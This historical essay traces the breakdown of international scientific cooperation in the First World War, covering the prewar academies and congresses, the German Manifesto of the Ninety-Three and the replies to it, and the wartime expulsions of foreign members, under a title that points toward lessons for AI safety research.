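# The collapse of scientific internationalism in the First World War, and what it implies for AI safety research in wartime

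## How scientists worked across borders before 1914

Before the First World War, scientists in Europe and North America shared journals, congresses and a federation of academies, and many believed their work was above politics. Within months of August 1914, they had split into hostile camps. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now rely on similar ties across the borders of rival states, which raises the question of how much they can learn from the earlier collapse.

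The academic community of 1914 was small. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the standard world directory of professors to count 36,777 of them at 973 universities, including 15,891 in medicine, biology, chemistry, physics or mathematics. Between 1900 and 1914, fewer than 3% of the scientists in the countries that would later fight each other moved abroad, and only about 1% moved to a future enemy country. Journals crossed borders far more readily. Harvard's library received a leading German chemistry journal about 26 days after publication, and the British weekly *Nature* after ten.

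### The association of academies

The International Association of Academies (IAA) stood at the head of the system and brought together the academies of the main scientific nations from 1899. An academy here is a learned society that elects its own members and has some official standing, like the Royal Society in London or the Académie des Sciences in Paris. The IAA grew out of a cartel that the German-speaking academies of Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Vienna formed in 1893 to pool their efforts. The historian Roy MacLeod, in *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise*, calls the cartel a national interest group in thin cosmopolitan disguise. The Royal Society sent observers to the cartel's meetings, and on its initiative the participants agreed at Wiesbaden in October 1899 to bring in other countries. MacLeod counts 19 academies in the IAA by the end, including those of Paris,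 Rome and Washington; other counts are a little higher.

The International Association of Academies (IAA) existed to start projects of general interest and to make exchange between countries easier. It had two sections, one for natural science and one for literature, antiquities and philosophy, and each country could usually send one academy to each. Germany was an exception because several of its cities had kept their own academies, and MacLeod thinks it was inevitable that German votes and the German language would dominate. The British strongly supported the association, while the French tolerated it.

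The International Association of Academies had no government subsidy, permanent seat or staff, and its member academies took turns running it. It could set up a committee, such as the International Brain Commission of 1903, which World Neurology's *The International Brain Commission (1903-1914)* describes as important in the history of neurology. It could also lend its name to a survey of earthquakes or of the shape of the Earth. But it depended on the national academies for people and money, and they were not obliged to provide either.

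The academies also wanted such a body to help them win back some of the initiative from specialist societies for chemistry, geology and physics, which were challenging their primacy. MacLeod writes that by 1900 the London and Paris academies risked looking like publishing houses and clubs.

### The catalogue, the congresses and the shared services

The largest joint product of these years was the International Catalogue of Scientific Literature, a yearly index of what the world's scientists had published. It responded to a fear of information overload, which the historian Robert Fox, in *The dream that never dies*, names as one consequence of the growth in international ventures. The Royal Society had taken on the indexing of nineteenth-century papers by itself, but saw in the 1890s that it could not do the same for the twentieth century. From 1896 it called conferences to plan a successor.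 The delegates agreed that a regional bureau in each participating country would collect, classify and index whatever scientists published there and send the entries to a central bureau in London. The central bureau edited them into 17 subject volumes a year, with indexes in English, French, German and Italian.

Paratext's *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature, 1901-1914 (Royal Society)*, a guide from a company that sells access to the entries, reproduces the list of 29 bureaus from the first issue of 1902. Queensland, Poland and Finland each had one, though Poland and Finland were not then independent states. Each bureau in effect controlled how much science its country appeared to produce, so it had good reason to be thorough. The series ended with the literature of 1914, after 238 volumes and more than a million entries.

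Scientists also met far more often than the previous generation had. Iaria and colleagues report 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, about thirty a year, and according to MacLeod, more were held in the two decades from 1890 than in the whole century before. The mathematicians' congress in Heidelberg in 1904 drew 204 delegates from Germany and 29 from France. At Cambridge in 1912, Germans still outnumbered the French by 70 to 45 among roughly 700 delegates, and the next congress was due in Stockholm in 1916.

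Some international meetings were small. The Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay paid for the first Solvay Conference, where 24 physicists met in Brussels in 1911. Marie Curie, Ernest Rutherford, Max Planck and Albert Einstein attended. Nine of the 24 worked in countries that would soon be on the German side of the war, as did nine of the 31 at the second conference in 1913.

Some research required observations from several countries. The Earth wobbles slightly on its axis, which shifts the latitude of every place by a tiny amount. To track the wobble, the International Geodetic Association, a body for measuring the Earth, set up six stations in 1899 in Japan, Russian Turkestan, Italy and the United States, all on the same parallel just north of 39 degrees. The observers watched the same stars, so errors in the star positions largely cancelled out. Comparing readings from different longitudes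 revealed the direction of the wobble as well as its size. The stations sent their readings to a central bureau in Potsdam, near Berlin. Astronomers shared news of discoveries in a similar way. An observatory that found a comet telegraphed its position to an office in Kiel, on Germany's Baltic coast, which wired it to subscribers before the comet had moved too far to find.

Both offices and the central bureau for earthquake research were in Germany. During the war, a Royal Society paper raised the question of whether Allied scientists could go on recognising such bureaus.

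### The camps, and Germany's weight

The war divided these countries into the Central Powers, the Allies and the neutrals. The Central Powers were Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria. Britain, France and, from 1917, the United States led the Allies, who also included Belgium, Italy, Japan and several smaller states. (Russia fought on the Allied side until 1917 but is not in the lists that Iaria and colleagues use, which follow a post-war classification.) The most important neutrals for science were the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries.

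Scientific strength was not evenly divided between the two sides. By the count of Iaria and colleagues, scientists in Germany had received more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, compared with 20% for Britain and 15% for France. The prizes began only in 1901, so these shares are based on a few dozen people and are a rough guide at best. But the congress figures and the standing of German as a scientific language also suggest that Germany led. A break in contact would cut Allied chemists off from the strongest single country in their field, and German chemists off from Britain, France and a fast-growing American community.

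### Internationalism as national competition

The historian Geert Somsen argues in *Committing to internationalism* that science is not international by nature. In his account, internationalism was a political position that scientists chose, and before 1914 the usual version of it left plenty of room for national pride. Congresses and associations let nations compare themselves and compete. Somsen's *Reconciling Science and Foreign Relations in The Hague* returns to a comparison with the Olympic Games that goes back to the historian Paul Forman. A country can show that its chemistry is the best only if other countries take part and everyone accepts the same rules. Some contemporaries instead described international work as a move away from national attachments. The Czech physicist Čeněk Strouhal, quoted in the Central European University course page *Between nations*, wrote in 1909 of experts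 seeking a unity that would "exclude politics".

Somsen's main example is Pieter Eijkman, a wealthy Dutch physician who wanted to build a world capital of science outside The Hague. Early in 1905 the Dutch were still arguing over where to build the Peace Palace, the future seat of an international court of arbitration. Eijkman and his secretary Paul Horrix chose that moment to open an office to promote internationalism, according to Stroom's *Den Haag Wereldhoofdstad = The Hague World Capital of Internationalism*, a catalogue entry from an art centre in the city. In a prospectus marked strictly confidential, the *Memorial of the Foundation of Internationalism* (1905), Eijkman promised "the dawn of an entirely new era in the history of civilisation".

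The scheme grew into a plan for a whole town in the dunes by the North Sea. The architect Karel de Bazel laid it out around a Monument for International Brotherhood, with three international academies, one for anthropology, one for the arts, and one for pedagogy, hygiene and economics. The plan also included a garden city for workers, where sociologists could do fieldwork, and the IAA was to add its headquarters later. The project needed 52 million guilders. Eijkman had always had the American steel magnate Andrew Carnegie in mind as the donor, because Carnegie was already paying for the Peace Palace, and he got an interview with him. Carnegie lost interest when he learned that the Dutch government did not officially support the plan. The only result was a failed bid by the Dutch academy, at the IAA's 1913 meeting in St Petersburg, to bring the association's headquarters to The Hague.

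Somsen finds the plan useful because of how Eijkman defended it. When people asked why a small country should occupy the centre of the world, Eijkman replied that the best hosts were nations "great in intellectual power, yet small in brute force", because the great powers could accept them without fear. Morocco and Siam were just as harmless but had no scientific prestige, whereas the Netherlands had its Nobel laureates. Belgium was a weaker candidate because it used French, a great power's language. Eijkman was therefore claiming a high rank for the Netherlands while presenting it as above national rivalry. He saw no conflict and wrote that scientific internationalism was "by no means at odds with nationalism". He called war the oldest form of internationalism and presented science as a continuation of it by other means.

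One could object that Eijkman's case proves little, because he was a rich enthusiast whose town was never built, and anyone trying to win over a government will appeal to national glory. The appeal failed with the Dutch government, which Somsen describes as preferring to keep a low profile and having long tried to decline Carnegie's Peace Palace. *A Tale of Two World Capitals*, which compares Eijkman's plan with the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet's plan for a world city near Brussels, finds the same mixture of motives in both, but Otlet was also an enthusiast.

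Better evidence comes from the founding papers that the British Academy has published, because the people in them were not trying to persuade the public. The IAA's rules left Britain without a seat in the literary section, since no British society covered history, philosophy and philology together. The Royal Society told a group of leading scholars this in November 1899, then spent more than a year deciding whether to take in those subjects itself, and declined. In June 1901 the scholars met at the British Museum. The classicist Sir Richard Jebb explained the IAA's constitution and the need for immediate action "from the standpoint of National prestige", and the meeting voted unanimously to form a society that would satisfy the IAA's requirements. According to the British Academy's (2019) own history, the royal charter followed in 1902. Scholars whom the Royal Society consulted in 1900 also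 hoped that official representation would encourage their subjects and make their methods more scientific. Still, these eminent people founded a national institution so that their country could be represented in an international one, and they saw nothing odd in saying so.

### What this predicts for a war

Eijkman, who died in May 1914, expected scientific internationalism to hold where the ordinary peace movement might not. He argued that scientists cooperated because they needed to, and that this need was a more solid base for peace than the pacifists' ideals alone.

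Somsen's account leads to a gloomier forecast. If international science was a place to display national greatness, most scientists could be expected to side with their governments quickly in a war, without a painful conflict of loyalties, and to use the reputations they had earned abroad to support the national cause. Quarrels over honour and over whether the other side had broken the rules would be bitter, because foreign recognition was a large part of what scientists had gained from the system. There was a small precedent in January 1871, when Louis Pasteur returned an honorary degree from the University of Bonn while German guns were shelling Paris. A century earlier, the Royal Society and the Académie des Sciences had kept electing each other's members while their countries fought, but scientists had not yet come to see their work as a national achievement.

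The International Association of Academies (IAA) had no money, staff or seat of its own, so it could do only what its members agreed to do. The members took turns running it, and the Berlin academy was in charge when the war began. Berlin proposed that the Dutch academy take over until the first general assembly after the war, when Berlin would resume control. The British responded well, but the French objected, and the proposal lapsed.

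Eijkman was partly right that need helped scientists cooperate. Observers in Italy and Japan could use the bureau in Potsdam whatever they thought of Germans, and figures could be exchanged without anyone meeting. This suggests that the routine services had a better chance of surviving a war than the congresses, although relying on an office in an enemy country was an obvious weakness.

On 1 August 1914 *The Times* printed a letter from British scholars urging the government not to fight Germany for the interests of distant countries. The Cambridge physicist J. J. Thomson was the first signatory. The letter, as MacLeod quotes it, argued that Germany led the way in the arts and sciences and that war on a nation so closely related to Britain would be a sin against civilisation. Britain declared war three days later.

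## The German manifesto of October 1914 and the replies to it

German troops invaded neutral Belgium on 4 August 1914, and Britain entered the war the same day. On 25 August German soldiers in Leuven (Louvain) killed civilians and set fire to buildings, and the university library burned. Baranov (2024), in *«Манифест девяноста трех» 1914 г*, puts the dead at 248. In September German guns hit the cathedral at Reims. On 4 October all the large German newspapers published the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three, in which 93 German scholars and artists responded to foreign accounts of these events and defended their country's conduct.

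By then the war of words was two months old. The philosopher Henri Bergson set the tone in France on 8 August, when he told the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences in Paris that civilisation was fighting barbarism. He called it a plain scientific duty to point out that Germany had gone back to savagery. British intellectuals took longer, partly because many Britons disliked an alliance with tsarist Russia. *Professoren im Propagandakrieg* (Sieg, 2014) dates the first statement by British academics to 14 September. Four days later *The Times* printed a declaration by 53 authors. It followed a meeting at which the head of Britain's war propaganda bureau had asked some two dozen writers for help. The declaration distinguished a good Germany, the country of Goethe, from the Germany of Prussian militarism. The Berlin manifesto was largely an attempt to refute this idea of two Germanys.

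Some German scientists had also broken with Britain before anyone drafted a manifesto. On 7 September, at the suggestion of the zoologist Ernst Haeckel, 31 professors publicly confirmed that they were giving up their British honours. The physicist Philipp Lenard gave the proceeds of his Royal Society medal to the families of fallen soldiers and told the press. Wolff (2001), in *Physiker im „Krieg der Geister“*, a study based on the physicists' letters, found that as early as 23 August Wilhelm Wien, a Nobel laureate at Würzburg, wanted to call off a radiology congress due to be held in Vienna in June 1915. Wien thought it impossible to work without prejudice alongside scholars from enemy countries. The Berlin astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, however, criticised the return of honours in a newspaper, and the Dutch physicist Pieter Zeeman told a German friend he was glad that only a small minority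 had joined in.

### Six denials

Six paragraphs of the manifesto open with "It is not true", and in each the signatories rejected one charge against Germany. They first denied that Germany had caused the war, saying that neither the people, the government nor the Kaiser had wanted it. On Belgium, they argued that France and Britain had already decided to violate its neutrality, with Belgian agreement, and that it would have been suicide for Germany not to move first. They insisted that German soldiers had touched no Belgian's life or property except in desperate self-defence, claiming that civilians had shot at them from ambush, mutilated the wounded and murdered doctors. The full English text is in vom Brocke, *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three*.

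The signatories claimed that the troops at Leuven had reluctantly shelled part of the town in retaliation and had then saved the famous town hall from the flames. They did not mention the library. They came closest when they granted that every German would regret the destruction of works of art, but they refused to accept defeat to preserve one. The fifth denial concerned international law. In it they in turn accused Russian troops of butchering women and children in the east, and added that states which set "Mongolians and Negroes against the white race" had no right to pose as defenders of European civilisation.

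The sixth denial had the longest-lasting consequences. Allied writers said that they were fighting German militarism and had no quarrel with German culture. The signatories rejected this distinction, writing that German culture would have perished long ago without militarism and that the army and the people were one. Wolff thinks they wanted to stop foreigners from condemning German militarism while admiring German culture. He adds that they succeeded in a sense, because foreigners believed them and held the culture responsible for the army.

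The signatories offered no evidence for their claims. They asked readers abroad to believe them because of who they were, and pledged "our names and our honor". Somsen's account of prewar internationalism would lead us to expect such an appeal.

In May 1915 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained to Wien why the manifesto had been received so badly. The signatories, he wrote, had made solemn and very definite statements about things they could not have known. Nobody could have reproached them for a patriotic appeal to students, or for saying "we cannot believe it" instead of "it is not true". Wien was certain, and had assured a correspondent in Greece that none of the accusations was true. When Lorentz pointed him to letters and French pamphlets on German war crimes, Wien turned to the Prussian War Ministry.

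### Who wrote it, and who had read it

According to Sieg, the writer Ludwig Fulda, who chaired the Berlin branch of the Goethe League, drafted the manifesto and revised it with another writer, Hermann Sudermann. Georg Reicke, Berlin's second mayor, then wrote the final version. Baranov, who relies on Jürgen von Ungern-Sternberg's detailed study of the manifesto, names the same three men and says that Reicke sharpened the wording in the tradition of Luther's 95 theses. The abstract that accompanies vom Brocke's text instead names the classicist Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, as did the historian Fritz Fischer. Sieg rejects this, and his account is specific enough to settle the question. Wilamowitz only signed the manifesto, but he wrote the university teachers' declaration of 16 October, according to the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, which probably explains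 the mix-up.

The correction matters politically because Fulda and his friends were liberals. Wilamowitz was a conservative nobleman, and a manifesto written by him would have fit the picture of a backward-looking nationalism. Writers and scholars had founded the Goethe League in 1900 to fight a censorship bill that Wilhelm II had initiated, and they had opposed his cultural policy ever since.

The state was nonetheless involved. On 9 September a Berlin newspaper reported that British propaganda was being well received in neutral Denmark, and a businessman then urged Sudermann to organise a reply. Separately, a captain at the Imperial Naval Office who favoured active counter-propaganda was in close contact with Fulda, Reicke and Theodor Wiegand, an archaeologist who also represented the foreign ministry. Baranov contrasts the naivety of the signatories, real or pretended, with the cold planning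 of the campaign around them.

The organisers hoped for 40 or 50 names. They deliberately left out politicians, industrialists, senior officials and known pacifists. They canvassed mostly by telegraph, and most of those who agreed had not seen the full text. Members of the Goethe League were used to lending their names to protests against censorship in this way. The mathematician Felix Klein had heard that the wording was not yet final. The economist Lujo Brentano agreed by telegraph and bitterly regretted it when he read the result. Foerster's name may have been added without his consent. The Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert is the only person known to have refused at once.

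Wolff counts 15 natural scientists among the 93 signatories. Adding seven professors of medicine gives MacLeod's total of 22, a little under a quarter of the list. Many of the others were artists, theologians and writers. The scientists were among the most famous in the world, and eight already had a Nobel Prize: the physicists Wien, Lenard and Wilhelm Röntgen, the discoverer of X-rays; the chemists Adolf von Baeyer, Emil Fischer and Wilhelm Ostwald; and Emil von Behring and Paul Ehrlich in medicine. Max Planck, Fritz Haber, Walther Nernst and Richard Willstätter won one later. The Max Planck Society's *War-crazed scientists* names five signatories with ties to the society's predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, including its president, the theologian Adolf von Harnack.

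The organisers had the text translated into ten languages and posted it in thousands of letters to scholars, clergymen and politicians in neutral countries. Neutral readers mattered most, and Wien found their reactions very negative.

### The university teachers and the replies

The 93 were an elite, and a hopeful reader abroad might have supposed that ordinary professors thought differently. On 16 October the Declaration of the University Teachers of the German Reich appeared with more than 4,000 names by Wolff's count, or over 3,000 by Baranov's. Either figure takes in most of the teaching staff of the country's 53 universities and technical colleges. They declared that the army and the people shared one spirit and that military service made young men fit for science too. European culture as a whole, they believed, depended on the victory of German "militarism", by which they meant discipline,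 loyalty and self-sacrifice. The universities also issued an official statement of their own to universities abroad. They had drafted it in September but seem to have held it back from the press until 17 October. (Russian rectors issued a joint letter of support for their own government in March 2022.)

The harshest early British attack came from the chemist William Ramsay, a Nobel laureate who had long held up German methods as an example to his British colleagues. On 1 August he had signed the letter in *The Times* against war with Germany. On 8 October he wrote in *Nature* that German ideals were infinitely far from those of a true man of science, and that all well-meaning people found German methods repugnant. MacLeod reports that few scientists joined him in disparaging German science itself.

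British scholars replied collectively on 21 October. Wolff counts 117 signatories and MacLeod 120, among them Ramsay, J. J. Thomson, Lord Rayleigh, Oliver Lodge and the physicist William Henry Bragg. They were responding to the universities' statement and knew the other appeals. In the extracts that the University of Stuttgart reproduces, they called the German denunciation of Britain so baseless that they could hardly believe it was the professors' considered opinion. As proof of German aggression they cited Nietzsche, the historian Treitschke, the former chancellor Bülow and General von Bernhardi, but no German scientist. They pointed out that only German armies had deliberately destroyed or bombarded monuments such as the library at Leuven. They professed "a real and deep admiration for German scholarship and science" but blamed the war on "a military system and its lawless dreams of conquest".

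Wolff correctly observes that the reply's argument followed the British government's line throughout. But its signatories still distinguished between German learning and the German army, a distinction the 93 had deliberately rejected. A German scientist who wanted to accept that distinction would have had to disown the manifesto.

A copy of the reply to the manifesto reached Wien in December. He wrote to six of the signatories he knew personally, clearing the letter with the military censor and sending it through the American consulate in Munich. He told them that the reply had destroyed his hope of renewing relations in the foreseeable future. Bragg answered kindly that "the memories of our German friendships are still warm" and would remain so, even if it proved impossible to renew them. Wien wrote back in similar terms, and a Norwegian colleague forwarded the letter.

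At about the same time, Wien persuaded several prominent colleagues to sign an appeal asking German-speaking physicists not to cite English work more often than German. Another German physicist, Friedrich Paschen, refused. The physicist Johannes Stark had urged Wien to write the appeal after taking offence at a letter from Lorentz and Paul Ehrenfest in the neutral Netherlands. They had sent Stark a Dutch doctor's report contradicting the rumours that Belgian civilians had mutilated German soldiers.

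According to Sieg, Russian professors were the first to answer the manifesto. Many had studied in Germany and were disappointed to see their old teachers defend militarism and describe the Russian army as wild hordes. Sieg accepts their complaint about the insult but adds that they knew little about the destruction in East Prussia, and he finds self-righteousness on all sides.

Feelings were stronger in France, which the German army had invaded. The academies in Paris moved to expel German members who had signed the manifesto. In 1915 the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem wrote that Germans put their country above science and that German researchers worked so hard out of patriotism. He thus agreed with the 93 signatories on the most important point, that German science could not be separated from the German state.

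### Four signatures

Within days of the manifesto, the Berlin physiologist Georg Friedrich Nicolai drafted a reply from inside Germany, the "Manifesto to the Europeans". Albert Einstein and Foerster worked on it with him. In the opening, which Pastreich reproduces in English in *Manifesto to the Europeans*, the writers observe that technology and traffic were drawing countries towards a common world civilisation just as the war tore them apart. They wanted educated people everywhere to use their influence to ensure that the terms of peace did not cause another war, and hoped Europe could become an organic whole.

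Nicolai sent the text to a large number of professors. The notes on the *Manifesto to the Europeans* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein record only one further signature, that of Otto Buek, a philosophy graduate with no university post. Several others expressed sympathy but did not sign. Publication seemed pointless with only four names, and the text first appeared in print in 1917, in the introduction to a book that Nicolai published in Switzerland. Foerster's name was on both manifestos, though he may not have signed the first himself.

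The count of four signatures against several thousand probably overstates the unanimity, because a professor who signed the declaration of 16 October was doing what nearly all his colleagues did, while one who signed Nicolai's text would have stood almost alone in wartime. Nicolai still faced hostility for it after the war. In January 1920 nationalist students rioted at his lectures in Berlin and newspapers campaigned against him. A group of academics issued a statement in his defence, printed in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein as *In Support of Georg Nicolai* (1920).

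### Planck's letter and Wehberg's survey

Planck was the most prominent signatory to qualify his support during the war. Lorentz discussed the manifesto with him on a visit to Berlin in the spring of 1915. Planck maintained that Germany was only defending itself, but he accepted Lorentz's suggestion of a dignified statement that Germans regarded other cultures as their equals and wanted to work with them again. He ruled out a joint retraction by all 93 signatories on both substantive and practical grounds. In February 1916, almost a year after their discussion, he sent Lorentz an open letter that four other scholars also supported.

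In the first version of his letter, Planck described the manifesto as self-defence against an unprecedented "campaign of slander". The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein record that Lorentz liked the rest of the letter but objected to "slander", and urged Planck to explain that German intellectuals had acted out of instinctive solidarity with their government and people. Planck revised the text accordingly, and it appeared in a Dutch newspaper in April 1916, then in German papers and a British astronomy journal. He told Lorentz that his main purpose had been to unburden his conscience, which had weighed on him for months.

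Planck did not take back any of the six denials. MacLeod points out that his wording reaffirmed that the cause of German scholars and artists was inseparable from that of the German army, and he thinks it gave little comfort to colleagues in countries at war with Germany. In private, Planck's defence was that he had signed the manifesto without knowing its wording. Einstein passed this on to Lorentz in August 1915 and said the same of Fischer, and Planck described the circumstances to Klein in 1919.

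After the war the jurist Hans Wehberg wrote to all the surviving signatories to ask what they now thought of the manifesto. *Tragic Mistake*, an American press report held by Utah Digital Newspapers, gives 78 survivors, of whom 39 expressed regret, 16 stood by it and 23 did not answer. *"Kultur" Manifesto*, a cable printed in New Zealand in November 1920 and held by Papers Past, also gives 16 who stood by it, but counts 18 signatories dead and 17 who did not answer, which would leave 42 who recanted. On these figures, half of the survivors or slightly more disowned the manifesto.

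I would not lean hard on these figures, and neither should a reader who wants to know what the signatories believed in 1914.

The replies came after Germany had lost the war, and Wehberg was not neutral, since he called the manifesto a tragic mistake that had harmed Germany. Those who recanted also gave different reasons. Some said that they had lent their names without seeing the text, and others that they had since realized their mistake. The writer Herbert Eulenberg explained that the signatories had believed Germany was the victim of an underhand attack. The historians Eduard Meyer and Max Lenz were among the 16 who stood by the manifesto. One of the 16 had reread it sentence by sentence and found no line that he could not still sign. Wehberg believed that false pride had kept many others from publicly admitting their error.

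### Did the manifesto cause the rupture?

In an essay on the manifesto, MacLeod writes that few events in the history of modern science are cited as often as a tipping point. On this view, Allied and American scientists afterwards saw no alternative to all-out war against the Central Powers. His study of the academies supports a version of that view. Few British scientists had joined Ramsay's attack on German science, but the manifesto united Allied scientists, who read it as a rejection of internationalism and a declaration of scientific war.

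The manifesto was probably not solely to blame, since Bergson had spoken of barbarism, Haeckel's group had given up their honours and Wien had written off the Vienna congress before Fulda began drafting it. The Allies would also have had other grounds for resentment without it. The British reply dwelt on Leuven and Reims and responded most directly to the universities' statement, which already existed in September. The declaration of 16 October would very likely have appeared anyway, and German professors would still have been on record defending the army, though with fewer famous names at the top.

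A more suspicious reading is that the manifesto gave the Allies grounds for an exclusion they wanted anyway. Some evidence supports this. MacLeod describes the Allied academies' plans from 1918 as an effort to replace German predominance with an Allied alternative. The rule they adopted in 1919 also barred Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, although the manifesto was a German document, and it made no exception for Germans like Hilbert who had refused to sign.

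But the evidence for that motive comes mostly from the end of the war, and there is little from Britain in 1914. The scholars who answered the Germans that October made a point of praising German science, and the Royal Society kept the four members who had signed the manifesto until the war was over. People looking for a pretext would have used it sooner. It seems more likely that the invasion of Belgium broke off contact, that the manifesto turned a quarrel between states into a grievance against named colleagues, and that those who wanted a new order in 1918 made use of that existing grievance.

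Lorentz's criticism is the best evidence that the grievance was genuine. He came from a neutral country, had nothing to gain from Allied dominance and spent the war trying to keep the two sides talking, yet he told Wien that the signatories had vouched for things they could not have known.

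## What the war cut and what kept running, 1914 to 1918

When war broke out, several scientists were in enemy countries. The Potsdam astronomer Erwin Freundlich had gone to Russia for the solar eclipse of August 1914, hoping to test Einstein's idea that gravity bends starlight, and the Russians interned him. The German physicist Peter Pringsheim was interned in Australia, where he had attended a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. James Chadwick, who later discovered the neutron, was working in Berlin and spent the war in a camp for Englishmen in the suburb of Ruhleben. Wolff cites letters from the autumn of 1915 in which Pringsheim and Chadwick each tried to get news of current research from Ernest Rutherford in Manchester. Well-placed friends could help. In Vienna the physicist Stefan Meyer intervened for an English exchange student, whom he jokingly called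 his English prisoner of war, and the student went on working in Meyer's laboratory.

### Post, congresses and the IAA

Letters to enemy countries went through censors and neutral intermediaries, as Wien's did. Journals from the other side came months late or not at all. International conferences practically ceased, according to MacLeod. The mathematicians' meeting planned for Stockholm in 1916 never took place, and the IAA did no further work once the French objected to transferring it to the Dutch academy.

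Conditions were worst in occupied Belgium, where the universities and scientific societies stayed shut for four years. *The Local versus the Global in the history of relativity* (ten Hagen, 2020) describes the case of Théophile de Donder, a Brussels mathematical physicist who took a temporary post at a secondary school and tried from there to contribute to general relativity, Einstein's new theory of gravitation. De Donder depended on Lorentz, who sent him the literature and got his papers into Dutch journals. He complained to Lorentz that manuscripts crossed the border very slowly because of "the distrust awakened by mathematical symbols". In 1916 he announced equations for the gravitational field that he believed he had found independently. David Hilbert had derived them in Göttingen by a similar method nine months earlier, but De Donder learned of it only that August. He had also mistakenly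 neglected the curvature of space-time.

Ten Hagen does not blame all of this on the war. In March 1914, five months before the invasion, De Donder had already complained to Lorentz about the poor state of Belgian mathematical physics.

Research also nearly stopped in fields that nobody was quarrelling over. In 1912 the Austrian physicist Victor Hess found on a balloon flight that a penetrating radiation, now called cosmic rays, grew stronger with height. By 1914 the German Werner Kolhörster had confirmed this up to 9,200 metres. Physicists then did very little work on cosmic rays until some years after the war, according to Carlson and De Angelis (2010), in *Nationalism and internationalism in science*. One reason may have been that laboratories lost their researchers. At Wilhelm Wien's institute in Würzburg, most of the German staff and students were in the army or about to join it, and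 the foreigners had fled. A. J. Dempster, a Canadian doctoral student, left in a hurry and finished his doctorate in Chicago, though he would have liked to return.

### War work

The Académie des Sciences in Paris held its regular Monday meeting on 3 August 1914, the day Germany declared war on France. After the ordinary session, the members went into closed session and set up six committees on the military uses of science, with subjects ranging from aviation and radio to nutrition. The council of the Royal Society formed a war committee almost as quickly. By the middle of 1915, the Society's fellows were working closely with the Admiralty and the War Office.

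On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine gas from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. The chemist Fritz Haber, one of the 93 signatories, had developed the method at his Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin and supervised the attack in person. He recruited scientists for special gas troops, among them Otto Hahn, James Franck and Gustav Hertz, who all later won Nobel Prizes. The Paris academy responded by setting up a commission on poison gases and defences against them, and put 13 Paris laboratories to work on the problem. MacLeod reports that by 1917 more than a fifth of the shells the Allies fired on the Western Front contained gas. That spring the chemist Victor Grignard, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1912, sailed to the United States with a scientific mission to share what the French had learned. Rutherford accompanied the mission to Washington.

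War work brought Allied scientists closer together than they had been in peacetime. The American astronomer George Ellery Hale founded a National Research Council in 1916, before the United States entered the war, and he called the war the greatest chance yet to advance research in America. In December 1917 the council set up a committee to collect scientific results, decide how secret they were, and pass them between the United States and its European allies. The committee worked with army and navy intelligence and sent its material through the military attachés in London and Paris. Results in these fields still crossed borders, but the aim was to keep them from the enemy.

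### Expel, keep or postpone

The academies also had to decide whether to keep enemy scientists as foreign members. In Paris the five academies of the Institut de France expelled 17 of their 35 German corresponding members in 1914 and 1915. The Académie des Sciences expelled only four men, all of whom had signed the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three: the mathematician Felix Klein, the chemists Emil Fischer and Adolf von Baeyer, and the anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer.

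MacLeod reports that the members, meeting in closed session, voted 22 to 15 on 15 March 1915 to accept the principle of expelling signatories. Later that month they voted 19 to 4 to expel the four. (His text dates the second vote to 25 March and his note to 22 March. The note is probably right, because the 22nd was a Monday, like the 15th.) Since the majority also shrank, most of the opponents seem to have stayed away or abstained the second time.

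Two of the four, Klein and Waldeyer, were odd targets. On New Year's Eve 1914 Klein had written to the Berlin physicist Emil Warburg to correct a book that wrongly credited a German with discovering electromagnetism before the Dane Hans Christian Ørsted. In August 1914 Ernst Haeckel had asked the Prussian academy in Berlin to support a fiery declaration against Britain. Waldeyer and Hermann Diels, two of the academy's secretaries, refused and told him that members could sign such things as individuals. Mommsen recounts this episode in *Wissenschaft, Krieg und die Berliner Akademie der Wissenschaften*, along with what happened in Berlin after the French expulsions.

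In March 1915 the historians Eduard Meyer and Dietrich Schäfer and the classicist Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff demanded that the Prussian Academy in Berlin expel its French corresponding members. Mommsen thinks they had some reason to, given what Paris had done. Max Planck and the Egyptologist Adolf Erman led the resistance, and the argument lasted into July. It ended with a one-sentence motion, *Antrag M. Plancks und A. Ermans vom 15. Juli 1915*, in which Planck and Erman (1915) asked the academy to postpone any steps against academies in enemy countries until after the war. The motion passed a week later (Preußische Akademie der Wissenschaften, *Auszug aus dem Sitzungsprotokoll des Plenums vom 22. Juli 1915*, 1915), by what Mommsen describes as an extremely narrow majority. Planck also persuaded the other German academies to wait. Meyer kept pressing the matter, and the quarrel over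 expelling William Ramsay ended only when Ramsay died in 1916.

In a speech to the academy on 1 July, Planck said that the academy's honour had merged with that of the Prussian state for the duration of the fighting. But in the same speech he said that anyone who doubted that the nations would one day work together again was sinning against the spirit of science.

The Royal Society expelled nobody. It kept the four signatories and 13 other German foreign members on its list, and it was willing to print obituaries of Baeyer and Paul Ehrlich when they died. The hostility in London fell instead on Arthur Schuster, one of the society's secretaries, who was born in Frankfurt. The chemist Henry Armstrong held his birthplace against him so publicly that Joseph Larmor and Oliver Lodge had to defend him on the council. Schuster survived several attempts to force him out. Meanwhile, the Göttingen academy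 expelled him as an enemy.

The German army was using the Belgian academy's building in Brussels as a hospital. The Belgian members discussed expelling the Germans as a matter of moral hygiene but waited until February 1919 to do it. They then voted unanimously to remove all eleven German members, including some who had signed nothing and Baeyer, who had already died, but kept the Austrians and Hungarians.

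These decisions are hard to explain by national temperament, with vengeful French and phlegmatic British, because the votes in Paris and Berlin were close. The Paris academy would have rejected expulsion if four of the 22 had changed sides on 15 March, and Berlin came close to adopting it. The form of the question probably mattered too. The French voted on whether signatories deserved to be members, while Planck asked only for a delay, which a colleague could support without conceding anything about the French. Staying on a membership list did little for anyone during the war, since it brought no letters or results, but Berlin and London had fewer expulsions to reverse afterwards.

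### The physicists' declaration on England

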